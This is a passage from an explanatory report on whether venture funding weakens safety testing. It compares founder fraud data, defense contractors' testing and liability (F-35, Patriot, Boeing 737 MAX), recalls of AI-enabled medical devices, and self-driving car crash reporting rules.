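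The revision grouped investor-controlled and evenly split boards together and found that fraud was 88 percent more likely under founder control than in that group. The pattern also held when Dyck and colleagues compared the same company at different times, so it is less likely to be explained by certain founders being both prone to fraud and good at keeping control.

Investors who own more of a company usually also have more votes. In the November 2025 version, when investors' stake was 10 percentage points smaller, the fraud rate was about 17 percent higher.

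The third contract term is the liquidation preference, which sets how much holders of preferred stock receive before the founder does. A "1x" preference gives them back what they invested, and a "2x" preference gives them twice that. Some investors also have participation rights, which let them take their preference and then a share of what is left.

A high liquidation preference can make honesty costly for a founder. Suppose investors put $50 million into a drone company for half its shares, with a 2x preference. In a sale, they can take the first $100 million or half the price, whichever is more. The founder owns the other half and has just seen disappointing test results. If the founder reveals them, the company will sell for $90 million, all of which goes to the investors. If the founder hides them, there is a 10 percent chance of a sale at $500 million, and otherwise the company will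 be worthless, so hiding them is worth $25 million to the founder on average. With a 1x preference, the founder would get $40 million from an honest sale, which is more than hiding the results would be worth even if nobody ever punished the lie.

The evidence points the same way but is weaker than the evidence on boards. Dyck and colleagues combined high preferences and participation rights into one index, and a one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with about 17 percent more fraud. According to the revision, only 2.7 percent of rounds, weighted by size, have preferences above 1x. But an ordinary preference can also leave a founder with little to lose if the company has raised a lot of money. The SEC calculated in 2018 that Holmes would make nothing from a sale of Theranos until investors had received over $750 million, close to the amount the company had raised.

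Fraud was also more common in companies with many investors, perhaps because each one left the checking to the others. It was less common when the lead investor had a long record of successful exits. The founders' education and previous startup experience were weak predictors of fraud.

### What happens to founders afterwards

Dyck and colleagues conclude that the venture market does not discipline founders for fraud. They matched each founder accused of fraud with three others of similar age, education and experience who had never faced a fraud charge. Over the next six years, the accused founders started at least as many new venture-backed companies as the others did.

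That conclusion is about venture funding, and courts can still punish founders severely. Holmes was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison. Faheid (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, reported that she is due to move to the halfway house in August 2027. But prison is unusual even among cases that led to legal action. Many end in settlements without an admission of wrongdoing, so new investors may reasonably doubt that every founder who settled had lied.

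### Lawsuits as a measure of honesty

Only 28 percent of the SEC cases and 30 percent of those from Westlaw, a database of court records, involved false claims about a product. False financial information was much more common. A weapons startup that exaggerates its sales but tests its drones properly might end up in a fraud database, yet one that tells investors the truth about tests that were far too short is more dangerous to soldiers.

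Whether anyone sues also depends on whether the defendant can pay. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (2026) describes a former employee of the startup Teespring who won a judgment against the company but allegedly found it had no assets left. He then sued one of its investors. A newly listed company with plenty of cash is a more attractive target than a failed one. Shareholders tend to sue after a sharp fall in the share price, so if venture-backed companies have more volatile shares, they would face more suits even if they were as honest as other companies. The adjustment for size and growth would not fully correct for this.

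Among private companies, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Their shares have no daily market price, so each investor usually has to prove that they relied on a false statement, which makes a class action very difficult. Investors who tried to bring one against Theranos failed for this reason. Anduril, Shield AI and Saronic are all private, so a lack of fraud suits against them would be weak evidence that their claims are accurate.

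Detected fraud is at least as common at large public companies, which include most established defense contractors. According to the revision, in an average year about 0.5 percent of venture-backed companies that had raised at least $10 million were committing a fraud that later came to light. Dyck and colleagues cite another study's figure of about 1 percent for American public companies. Public companies face much closer scrutiny, so the true rate of fraud could still be higher at venture-backed companies. Neither figure covers defense companies separately.

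### Weak oversight or pressure for speed

Broughman and Wansley argue that venture investors push cautious founders to take more risk. But fraud is less common where investors control the board, which suggests that investors do not also push founders to lie. In the fraud cases, investors seem to have supervised founders too little.

The two accounts can both be right, because fraud is different from taking risks. Investors were among the victims in 88 percent of the SEC cases. They can want a company to launch early and still want to know how its tests went. Directors who hear that a drone sometimes ignores its abort command might vote to ship it anyway, and if nobody lied to investors, the decision would not show up as fraud. Investor control of a board might therefore lead a company to report test results more honestly without leading it to test for longer.

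Both accounts also offer reasons why investors might be lenient with founders. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors treat founders generously in return for taking risks. Dyck and colleagues accept that investors might knowingly tolerate some fraud if weak supervision also produces more big wins. Investors would then bear some responsibility for the lies even if they never asked for them. In *Venture capital has a fraud problem*, a post for the corporate governance institute ECGI, Dyck and colleagues go further and call venture fraud a "predictable outcome" of how the market works. Their paper is more careful and describes the results on boards and contracts as correlations.

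One finding, though, is consistent with the idea that pressure leads founders to commit fraud. In the November version, a 10 percent higher valuation was associated with a fraud rate about 30 percent higher. Dyck and colleagues suggest that founders lie to meet the expectations behind a high valuation, though they note that valuable companies are also more likely to be sued. Startups that first raised venture money when valuations in their industry were high were also more likely to commit fraud later. Defense startups are now raising money while valuations in their industry are high. A young company with a high valuation and no large contract may have little besides its test results to justify that valuation.

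## What established defense contractors are paid to do, and how they fail

Established defense contractors rarely have to raise money between tests. The Pentagon pays for most of their development work, approves the test plans and runs the final trials, so they usually have more time and money for testing than startups do. Yet many of their weapons go into production before testing ends, because the officials who run weapons programs and the politicians who fund them are often in a hurry too.

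### Who pays for the tests and who runs them

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how contractors and the government divide testing. Both carry out developmental tests, which look for faults in the design. The government carries out operational tests, as well as live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives an attack and how much damage it can do. Each military service has its own test organizations. By law, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the operational test plans for every major program. In May 2025, the defense secretary ordered cuts to the director's staff.

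If a missile needs another $50 million of trials, they cost the contractor nothing under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee and the full $50 million under a fixed-price contract. Some cost-plus contracts reduce the fee when costs run over. If the contractor bears 20 percent of the overrun, the trials cost it $10 million.

Cost-plus contracts give a contractor little reason to finish early. Federal law forbids fees that rise automatically with costs, so an overrun adds no profit on the original work. But a longer program keeps the contractor's engineers employed at the government's expense, and work the government adds usually brings a new fee.

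Established contractors do not always work on these terms. Boeing is developing the Air Force's T-7A training jet and the next presidential aircraft under fixed-price contracts, so it loses money when the planes run late. Northrop Grumman has a cost-plus deal for a new torpedo under an other transaction agreement, the kind of contract many startups use.

### Production before the end of testing

The Pentagon deliberately starts some production before testing ends, because operational testers need weapons like the ones troops will use. It usually buys a first batch at a low production rate and waits for the test results before buying at the full rate. If testing takes long enough, though, the first batch can become very large.

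The Pentagon began buying Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter years before testing was finished. It ordered the first production jets in 2007, but formal operational testing did not begin until December 2018. In 2012, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice." The last trials needed a simulator of modern air defenses that was years late, and pilots finished them in September 2023. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, Lockheed had delivered about 1,000 jets. When tests exposed faults, engineers had to fix them in finished aircraft as well as on the production line.

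The Pentagon used its power to refuse deliveries in July 2023, when it stopped accepting new F-35s because their upgraded computers had not finished testing. Lockheed kept building the jets and parked them. A year later, the Pentagon began accepting them again with software that was good enough for training but not for combat. Software problems continue and, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), might delay the F-35's use of a new Raytheon bomb by two years, on top of an earlier two-year delay.

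Pressure to produce early begins well before the first test. GAO found that officials regularly start programs with optimistic assumptions about how a weapon will perform in testing. When tests reveal faults, the program falls behind schedule and costs more, and officials cite testing as a cause of the delay. Budget rules make this worse because military leaders have to secure long-term funding before they fully understand what they need, according to Legis1's summary of a June 2026 GAO report. This gives them a reason to sign large contracts quickly, before the money goes to another program. Once a production line is running, it is hard to stop because it supports jobs in many congressional districts.

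The military can end up buying equipment that mostly goes into storage. In the June report, GAO says the Army has spent eight years on an augmented-reality headset. The Army received nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which don't meet soldiers' needs and will be stored, though testers may use some of them. Microsoft, which made the headset, is neither a startup nor a traditional defense contractor, so the Army's buying habits probably mattered more than the type of company.

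GAO's annual assessment describes similar risks at established contractors as of January 2026:

| Program | Contractor and type of contract | Testing risk |
|---|---|---|
| T-7A training jet | Boeing, fixed-price | Production decision planned for April 2026, but most developmental testing due to finish two years later |
| FLRAA assault aircraft | Bell, partly cost-plus | Production start moved up 18 months |
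| VC-25B presidential aircraft | Boeing, fixed-price | Little time for testing, and only seven of 80 plans for showing that the aircraft is safe to fly approved by October 2025 |
| Mk 54 Mod 2 torpedo | Northrop Grumman, cost-plus | Possible production on limited or outdated test data, partly because it is hard to get a submarine as a target |

The T-7A's escape system was also not due to be fully qualified until after the production decision. The Air Force told GAO that it was weighing the risk of early production against the risk of continuing to train pilots in a 60-year-old jet. That is a serious argument, since old aircraft can be dangerous too. Early production does not mean that students will fly the T-7A before its escape system is ready, but it makes any fault more expensive to fix.

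The Army, which was the customer, rushed the assault aircraft. A March 2024 review rated the schedule high-risk and found that production could start up to 18 months late, but Army leaders ordered it to start 18 months early. Officials said the rush to deliver the first prototype also limited how much they could reduce the aircraft's weight beforehand.

The presidential aircraft was almost three years behind schedule when the Air Force began taking over its safety certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian regulator. This puts the Air Force, the customer, in charge of deciding whether the planes it is waiting for are safe to fly. Program officials said the change made technical problems easier to deal with and shifted risk from Boeing to the government.

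Slow programs are not necessarily well tested. The Pentagon's major programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, and 46 of the 72 with cost data reported cost increases over the past year, totaling $122 billion. Of the 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's faster route, which is meant to take no more than five years, between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. Only four of 19 programs on that route had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another route. These findings come from GAO, which reviews the costliest programs and does not compare them with startups' smaller ones, so they cannot show which kind of company tests better.

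An established contractor is more likely than a startup to survive a failed program. In November 2025, the Navy cut its order for Constellation-class frigates from 20 ships to two after years of trouble with the design. It plans to use $2 billion to find other work for the shipbuilder, Fincantieri Marinette Marine, and to train and retain workers. A startup that lost its only program would be unlikely to get the same help. Such help gives a contractor less reason to hide bad test results, but it also makes failure less costly.

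### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Raytheon's Patriot air defense system had been in service for almost two decades when it shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to a 2004 U.S. Army statement, the aircraft were a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and three people died. Patriot had classified one as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

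The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Patriot batteries also had weak data links, so a crew could be almost cut off from other radars and command posts. Patriot worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust its software.

That degree of automation made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people might react too slowly. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly to fight ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

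The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements, which matches 11 engagements, two of friendly aircraft and nine of missiles. Measured against allied flights, the rate was about one in 20,000. To rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 60,000 simulated flights without a mistake, more than any test range could fly with real aircraft. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote in its 2005 assessment that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

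More testing might not have prevented the deaths, because the military already knew about the identification problem from training exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Its public summary does not list a rushed schedule or Raytheon's finances as a cause, and crew training was the Army's job. But the full report is classified, and according to the summary, investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes. A startup's weapon could fail in much the same way if its crews had the same training and relied on the same identification equipment.

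Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths among allied forces. The board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army later changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. More human control should reduce mistaken shootings, but in a heavier attack it could let a missile through.

### Boeing and pressure from shareholders

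A listed company does not have to return its investors' money by a fixed date, but it reports its earnings every three months. Late deliveries soon show up in those reports, which puts pressure on executives, who are often paid partly in shares. General Atomics is family-owned, so it does not face this pressure.

Boeing's 737 MAX, a civilian airliner, is the best-known case of a publicly traded aerospace company putting its schedule ahead of safety. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011, when Airbus was winning orders for a more fuel-efficient version of the rival A320. One of the MAX's selling points was that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million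 per plane if its pilots needed the training.

A House committee that investigated the crashes concluded in 2020 that pressure over costs and the schedule had undermined safety. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The FAA could have stopped the product but was relying on false information, as were the people who could have stopped Theranos.

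It is harder to show that shareholders were responsible. Boeing spent more than $40 billion between 2013 and early 2019 buying back its own shares, which tends to raise the share price, so it could clearly have afforded more testing. But the buybacks do not show that investors asked for less testing, and competition with Airbus would have put a family-owned planemaker under pressure too.

Boeing had advantages that few startups have, including thousands of experienced engineers, decades of records on earlier 737s and a long relationship with its regulator. A drawback of that relationship was that the FAA relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work. Boeing also had far more to lose than a young startup. It was worth around $200 billion in 2018, and the crashes cost it over $20 billion. Its managers may have thought a fatal failure very unlikely, in which case even a huge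 potential loss would not have changed their decisions.

### When contractors have to pay for the harm they cause

Boeing has paid compensation to most of the victims' families. The maker of a defective weapon may owe its victims nothing, because of a rule that the U.S. Supreme Court laid down in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. Under the rule, called the government contractor defense, a company is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it can show that:

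- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them; and
- the company warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that nobody can sue the government over such design choices, and that suits against its contractors could interfere with those choices. An injured soldier generally cannot sue the government, so if the contractor's defense succeeds, nobody pays damages, though the soldier may receive veterans' benefits.

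The last condition gives companies a reason to disclose the dangers they know about, but much less reason to look for others. A company that skips a test and never discovers a fault has nothing to warn the government about and might still qualify for the defense.

Autonomous weapons may fit the rule poorly. Suppose the Army approves a requirement that a drone abort after five seconds without radio contact. If the drone does so, but five seconds proves too long, its maker would have a good chance of using the defense successfully. If the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and the specifications do not cover how to tell them apart, the maker would probably have more trouble. In 2010, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied the defense to a contractor that residents blamed for flooding in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, because the specifications for its work were not precise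 enough.

Startups could have weaker protection from lawsuits than established contractors. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates that the government contractor defense generally does not cover stock models or defects that the specifications don't address. A startup that designs a drone with investors' money and then offers it to several armies is selling something close to a stock model. An established contractor that builds to the government's own detailed design has a stronger claim to the defense. But a startup without the defense may be unable to pay damages, so victims may recover little from either company.

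*Hencely* arose from a suicide bombing at a U.S. base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, a services company, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. A lower court had blocked an injured soldier's suit because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning 6–3 because the military had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor's conduct. The dissenting justices warned that such trials would let judges and juries second-guess military decisions. The case concerned services, so its effect on suits over faulty weapons is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices.

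A company can also ask the government to cover its losses. Public Law 85-804, enacted in 1958, allows the military to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. The company must define the risk and disclose its insurance, and a senior official must approve the request. The government then pays for losses beyond the insurance, unless they result from willful misconduct or bad faith by the company's top managers. An indemnity is better for victims than the *Boyle* defense because it gives them someone who can pay.

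Startups and established contractors can both seek an indemnity. Like any protection from liability, it gives them less financial reason to test, unless the buyer refuses to accept the weapon without test results.

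## Medical device recalls and company ownership

Data on ownership and safety are better for medical devices than for weapons. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most devices that pose more than a low risk can be sold, and it publishes records of its decisions, recalls, injuries and malfunctions. Researchers can use these records to compare companies, though they contain little about how often doctors use each device. In one comparison of devices that use AI, publicly traded companies had far more recalls than private ones. This seems to contradict the idea that venture funding weakens testing, though differences in what the companies sell, and how widely, could explain much of the gap.

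### Clearance and approval

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Companies can sell most low-risk devices without FDA review beforehand. For a moderate-risk device, they usually take the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. They often don't have to test the device on people. High-risk devices, such as mechanical heart valves, generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Moderate-risk devices make up more than 95 percent of those the FDA reviews before sale (Cunningham and Kao, 2025, *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*).

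Suppose a startup writes software that highlights possible strokes on brain scans. It could choose an older stroke program as its predicate and use stored scans to show that its program does the same job about as well. It might never have to test whether patients do better when their doctors use the program. The next company can then use this program as its predicate, so a new device may be several steps removed from any that went through a trial.

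A predicate can also turn out to be dangerous. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, by the think tank CEPR, a critic of the agency, reports that researchers identified the predicates of 127 devices that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. In 44.1 percent of cases, a predicate had also had such a recall.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, in which the 510(k) route cost $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months. Premarket approval cost $75 million. Even the 510(k) route can use up much of a young company's cash. A startup can't get ahead of its competitors by skipping the review, because they need clearance too, but it can save time by doing no more than the FDA requires.

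### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records as of November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3 percent, many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall does not always take a product off the market, and some involve only a software update. Of the 182 recalls, 43.4 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was wrong diagnoses or measurements, which accounted for 109 recalls.

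Public companies had most of the recalls. The percentages in the table come from Lee and colleagues, and the other figures follow from their data.

| | Public companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of devices | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Number of devices | About 505 | About 445 |
| Share of recalls | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| Number of recalls | About 167 | About 15 |
| **Recalls per device** | **0.33** | **0.03** |
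| Share of recalled units | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Units per recall | About 10,500 | About 1,500 |

Lee and colleagues also estimated that the odds of a device having any recall were 5.9 times higher for public companies' devices than for private companies', with a 95 percent range of 2.4 to 14.6. They adjusted for the device's clinical evidence, its medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared it before 2020. If the adjustments made little difference, public companies recalled about 10 percent of their devices and private companies about 2 percent. The range is wide because only 60 devices were recalled.

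The odds of a recall were also 2.8 times higher (range 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a trial. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that validation is "not required, and so people don't do it."

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch faster, and they call for more research. Dai told Healthcare Brew that the result was surprising because the team had expected public companies to manage risk better. Dai also said that investors want to see newly cleared AI devices every year. This pressure would come from shareholders, as some critics allege at Boeing, rather than from venture funds. The study has no data on launch schedules or on what investors asked for.

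Its sample is also getting old. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) counted over 1,250 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list by July 2025, and ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* puts the total at about 1,450 by the end of that year. If startups make a larger share of the newer devices, the gap between public and private companies may have changed.

### Why public companies might have more recalls

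The number of units in use could explain much of the difference in recalls between companies. Suppose that two companies' AI programs each make a glaring error once in every 100,000 scans. One reads a million scans a year and makes about ten such errors. The other reads 10,000 scans a year and has about a 10 percent chance of making one. The first company will probably recall its program, while the second may never discover the problem.

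Lee and colleagues did not adjust for the number of units in use. Public companies' recalls involved about seven times as many units on average as private companies' recalls, which suggests that public companies' devices were more common in hospitals. However, there are no matching figures for the 890 devices that were not recalled.

Lee and colleagues counted each combination of a recall and a device separately, which probably widens the gap too. If a large manufacturer puts the same faulty software in ten scanner models, one mistake can count as ten recalls, while a startup with one product would have one. The odds ratio also treats the ten scanners as separate cases. Lee and colleagues describe no correction for this in their published method, so the uncertainty range should probably be wider than 2.4 to 14.6.

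Public and private companies may also make different products. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices on the FDA's list. Companies had recalled 12.1 percent of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of the 664 that were software alone. Devices with hardware, such as scanners, can also overheat or physically break. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty but not for whether a device included hardware, and large listed companies probably make most of the scanners.

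A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If public companies had made all 239 of the combined devices and ownership had no effect on recalls, public companies would have recalled about 7 percent of their devices and private companies about 2 percent, an odds ratio of about 3.5. Even under this extreme assumption, the ratio falls short of 5.9, but it is well within the range of 2.4 to 14.6.

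Some companies are also better at finding faults, or more willing to admit them. A large manufacturer has staff who collect hospitals' complaints, and lawyers who worry about failing to report them. Companies begin most recalls voluntarily, so one that looks hard for faults can have a worse record than one that doesn't. Theranos, which was private, kept its failed quality checks from the public for years. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a startup with a dozen hospital customers could fix a fault overnight without it entering the data.

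Recall rates can mislead in other comparisons as well. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Companies recalled 27.1 percent of those with premarket approval and 10.7 percent of those from the less strict 510(k) route. Stricter review is very unlikely to have made the devices worse. Devices that need premarket approval are riskier to begin with, and a fault in a heart valve gets more attention than one in a thermometer.

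Ownership may still affect recalls, but these data can't show by how much, or even whether public companies' devices are less safe in use.

### Private companies and venture-backed companies

Lee and colleagues sorted companies into established public companies, smaller public companies, private companies and a category labeled "established private acquisition." None of these categories separates companies with venture money from those without it. Families or private equity firms own some private device makers, and some public companies had venture backing until they listed.

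Of the recalled devices made by smaller public companies, 96.9 percent had no reported clinical validation, compared with 77.7 percent at established public companies and 40 percent at private ones. Many of the smaller public companies were probably venture-backed startups not long before, so they may have learned to skip tests while they were private. Pressure from their new shareholders could also explain the higher figure.

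The figures may be too limited to support either explanation. They cover only recalled devices, so they do not show how often each kind of company skipped validation overall. Private companies had only about 15 of the 182 recalls, so a few different cases could change their percentage a lot.

No published study appears to compare recalls or injuries at venture-backed device makers with those at other device makers. Yao followed surgical-device startups but measured bankruptcies and low-priced company sales, not safety. A researcher could combine the FDA's records with data on each company's investors when the FDA cleared its device, but finding out how many units were in use would be hard. Comparing a device's safety record before and after a large company buys the startup that makes it might help, because the device often stays much the same. But the new owner may sell far more units and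 keep better records of complaints.

In *Beneficial, Harmful, or Both*, Bendig, Hensellek and Schulte (2023) studied how investing in startups relates to drug recalls, using data from 2009 to 2017 on 75 large American companies in the S&P 500 share index. Companies that made a few venture investments in a year were more likely to have a recall the next year than companies that made none. Beyond a certain number of investments, the likelihood fell again. The researchers suggest that a company new to venture investing has to divert staff and attention from its own products, and that experienced investors learn enough from startups to make up for it.

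This finding is about the investors' own drugs, so it does not show whether their money made the startups' products more or less safe. The investments also may not have caused the recalls. Trouble in a company's own research might both lead it to look for ideas in startups and cause more recalls.

Bendig and colleagues also cite earlier research more closely related to ownership. It linked ownership by managers or families to fewer recalls, and it linked heavy debt, and share buybacks combined with cuts to research and marketing, to more recalls. Families often keep a company for decades, so these results fit the idea that owners' time horizons affect safety, but none of them concerns venture capital.

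### How well clinical evidence predicts recalls

If venture funding does lead companies to skip clinical tests, the harm depends on how much those tests would have prevented. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 7.8 percent of AI-enabled devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those that had one. But the difference shrank when they accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device that combined software and hardware and had no reported problems, they estimated that the chance of a recall in the first year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one. The uncertainty around these estimates was much larger than the gap between them.

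Ren and colleagues did not study ownership, but their results suggest that Lee and colleagues' odds ratio of 2.8 for missing validation may partly reflect the kinds of devices that companies choose to validate.

Some dangerous medical devices reach patients without clinical testing. In *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022*, See and colleagues (2024) studied heart devices that had the most serious kind of recall. According to FDA summaries, which may leave out some tests, only 6.2 percent of those from the 510(k) route had been clinically tested before sale, compared with 85 percent of those with full premarket approval. Many devices in the second group therefore had serious faults despite clinical testing.

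Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, examined 193 devices that won premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 35.2 percent of the devices had a serious recall by July 2025, typically 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months.

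Most characteristics of the devices and their trials did not predict serious recalls, but there were a few exceptions. Serious recalls were more common for devices that keep patients alive (46.7 percent, against 30.1 percent for others). They were also more common where the FDA had required another study after approval (40 percent against 22.6 percent), perhaps because the agency had correctly identified the riskier devices. Trial design was linked to the most serious recalls, which affected a third of devices whose trials had no comparison group and 6.3 percent of those whose trials compared patients treated at the same time.

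All 193 devices had passed the FDA's strictest review, so the study could not compare them with devices that had no trial, and its results do not justify skipping trials. With so few devices, the study could also have missed moderate effects. Companies traced 71.7 percent of the recalls to causes that existed before the device went on sale, most often its design, but a short trial would not necessarily have revealed them. For example, a trial of 300 patients would probably miss a fault that affects one patient in 2,000.

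### Deregulation, lawsuits and disclosure

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower risk class, which means lighter rules for everyone who makes it. Rogers compared types of devices that the agency had moved with similar types that it had not. For 12 types that went from high to moderate risk, serious injuries and deaths did not change consistently, although one estimate suggested that hospitalizations rose. For types that went from moderate to low risk, and so no longer needed clearance, hospitalizations were 61 to 71 percent lower than Rogers would otherwise have expected. Deaths seemed to fall too, but they were so rare that the estimate is uncertain.

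Devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them. Rogers's explanation is that clearance had helped to protect companies from lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company could often defend itself by arguing that it had complied with the FDA's requirements. Without clearance, it lost that defense and had more to fear from lawsuits by injured patients. Safety improved mostly at large companies, which had enough money to pay damages. Small companies are partly judgment-proof, and after deregulation, a growing share of the injury claims against them ended in bankruptcy.

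A later round of deregulation, in 2015, supports this explanation. It covered devices whose makers had already lost the legal protection, and Rogers found no improvement in safety, so dropping the review was not enough by itself. The protection resembles the government contractor defense for weapons, which also depends on official approval. If the Pentagon relaxed its testing rules but contractors kept their defense, Rogers's results would give little reason to expect safer weapons.

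The age of the technology also mattered. By Rogers's estimates, moving a device type from high to moderate risk tended to make it safer only if the type had existed for more than about 30 years, or about 63 years for a move from moderate to low risk. Engineers know how an old type of device tends to fail and can write standards to prevent it. These ages are rough, and the FDA had picked types that it already considered relatively safe. Still, the kind of neural network that many new drones use to recognize targets came into wide use only in the 2010s, so outside review before release should be more useful for those weapons than for the devices Rogers studied.

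Strict review also discourages submissions, especially from startups. When the FDA reclassified device types from high to moderate risk, the companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced. Patients may have waited years for some of those products. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check their products' safety.

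Lawsuits seem to make large companies more careful. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced a large group of suits over one type of device, it became about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA with a new device of that type. The suits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon afterward. Reports about devices introduced during or after the suits were less likely to involve deaths and injuries than reports about earlier devices.

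Galasso and Luo's sample contains no startups, and a startup might not survive seven years of lawsuits. Their results also depend on courts being willing to hear the cases. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that premarket approval blocks many suits under state law, and suits over approved devices became less common afterwards.

Patients and their lawyers also need to know that a device has failed. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of injuries and malfunctions to a nonpublic database. A former FDA deputy commissioner had not known about it, and sales representatives could ignore the hidden reports when describing a device's safety. Journalists at Kaiser Health News revealed the program in March 2019. Three months later, the FDA ended it and released 6 million reports on about 100 types of device. The public database held 9 million reports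 from the same period, so anyone comparing manufacturers using only public data would have missed two-fifths of the total.

Cunningham and Kao found that applications for new devices then fell by 19 percent in the affected markets compared with others. Companies seem to have reacted mainly to what they learned about their competitors' products, and many established manufacturers moved their research elsewhere. Companies new to those markets tended to develop more novel and safer devices. But Cunningham and Kao judged safety partly by how many patents dealt with it, so it is not yet clear whether fewer patients were hurt.

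## Self-driving car accidents under different owners

Companies that build self-driving cars in the United States mostly decide for themselves when the cars are ready for the road, whereas makers of moderate- or high-risk medical devices usually need the FDA's permission to sell them. Governments step in later, through crash reports, recalls and permit suspensions. Venture funds, carmakers and Google's parent Alphabet have all owned self-driving car companies, so the companies' accidents might show whether the type of owner matters. Investigators have examined two accidents in detail. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along the street. In both cases the investigators blamed poor management and did not list pressure from investors among the causes.

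### Permits, crash reports and recalls

Car manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards for features such as brakes and air bags. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve new models, but manufacturers must recall defective vehicles. For a self-driving car, a recall is often just a software update. A company needs an exemption only if its vehicle does not meet the standards, as with Amazon's Zoox robotaxi, which has no steering wheel.

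Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. When the system was on during the 30 seconds before a crash on a public road, the company must report the crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must also report some less serious crashes of self-driving cars.

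The third amendment to the order took effect in June 2025. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, criticized it for dropping the requirement to report crashes in which a car with driver assistance needs towing but nothing more serious happens. NHTSA's chief counsel, quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster". In the spring of 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on extending and modifying the reporting rules, and Consumer Reports (2026) responded.

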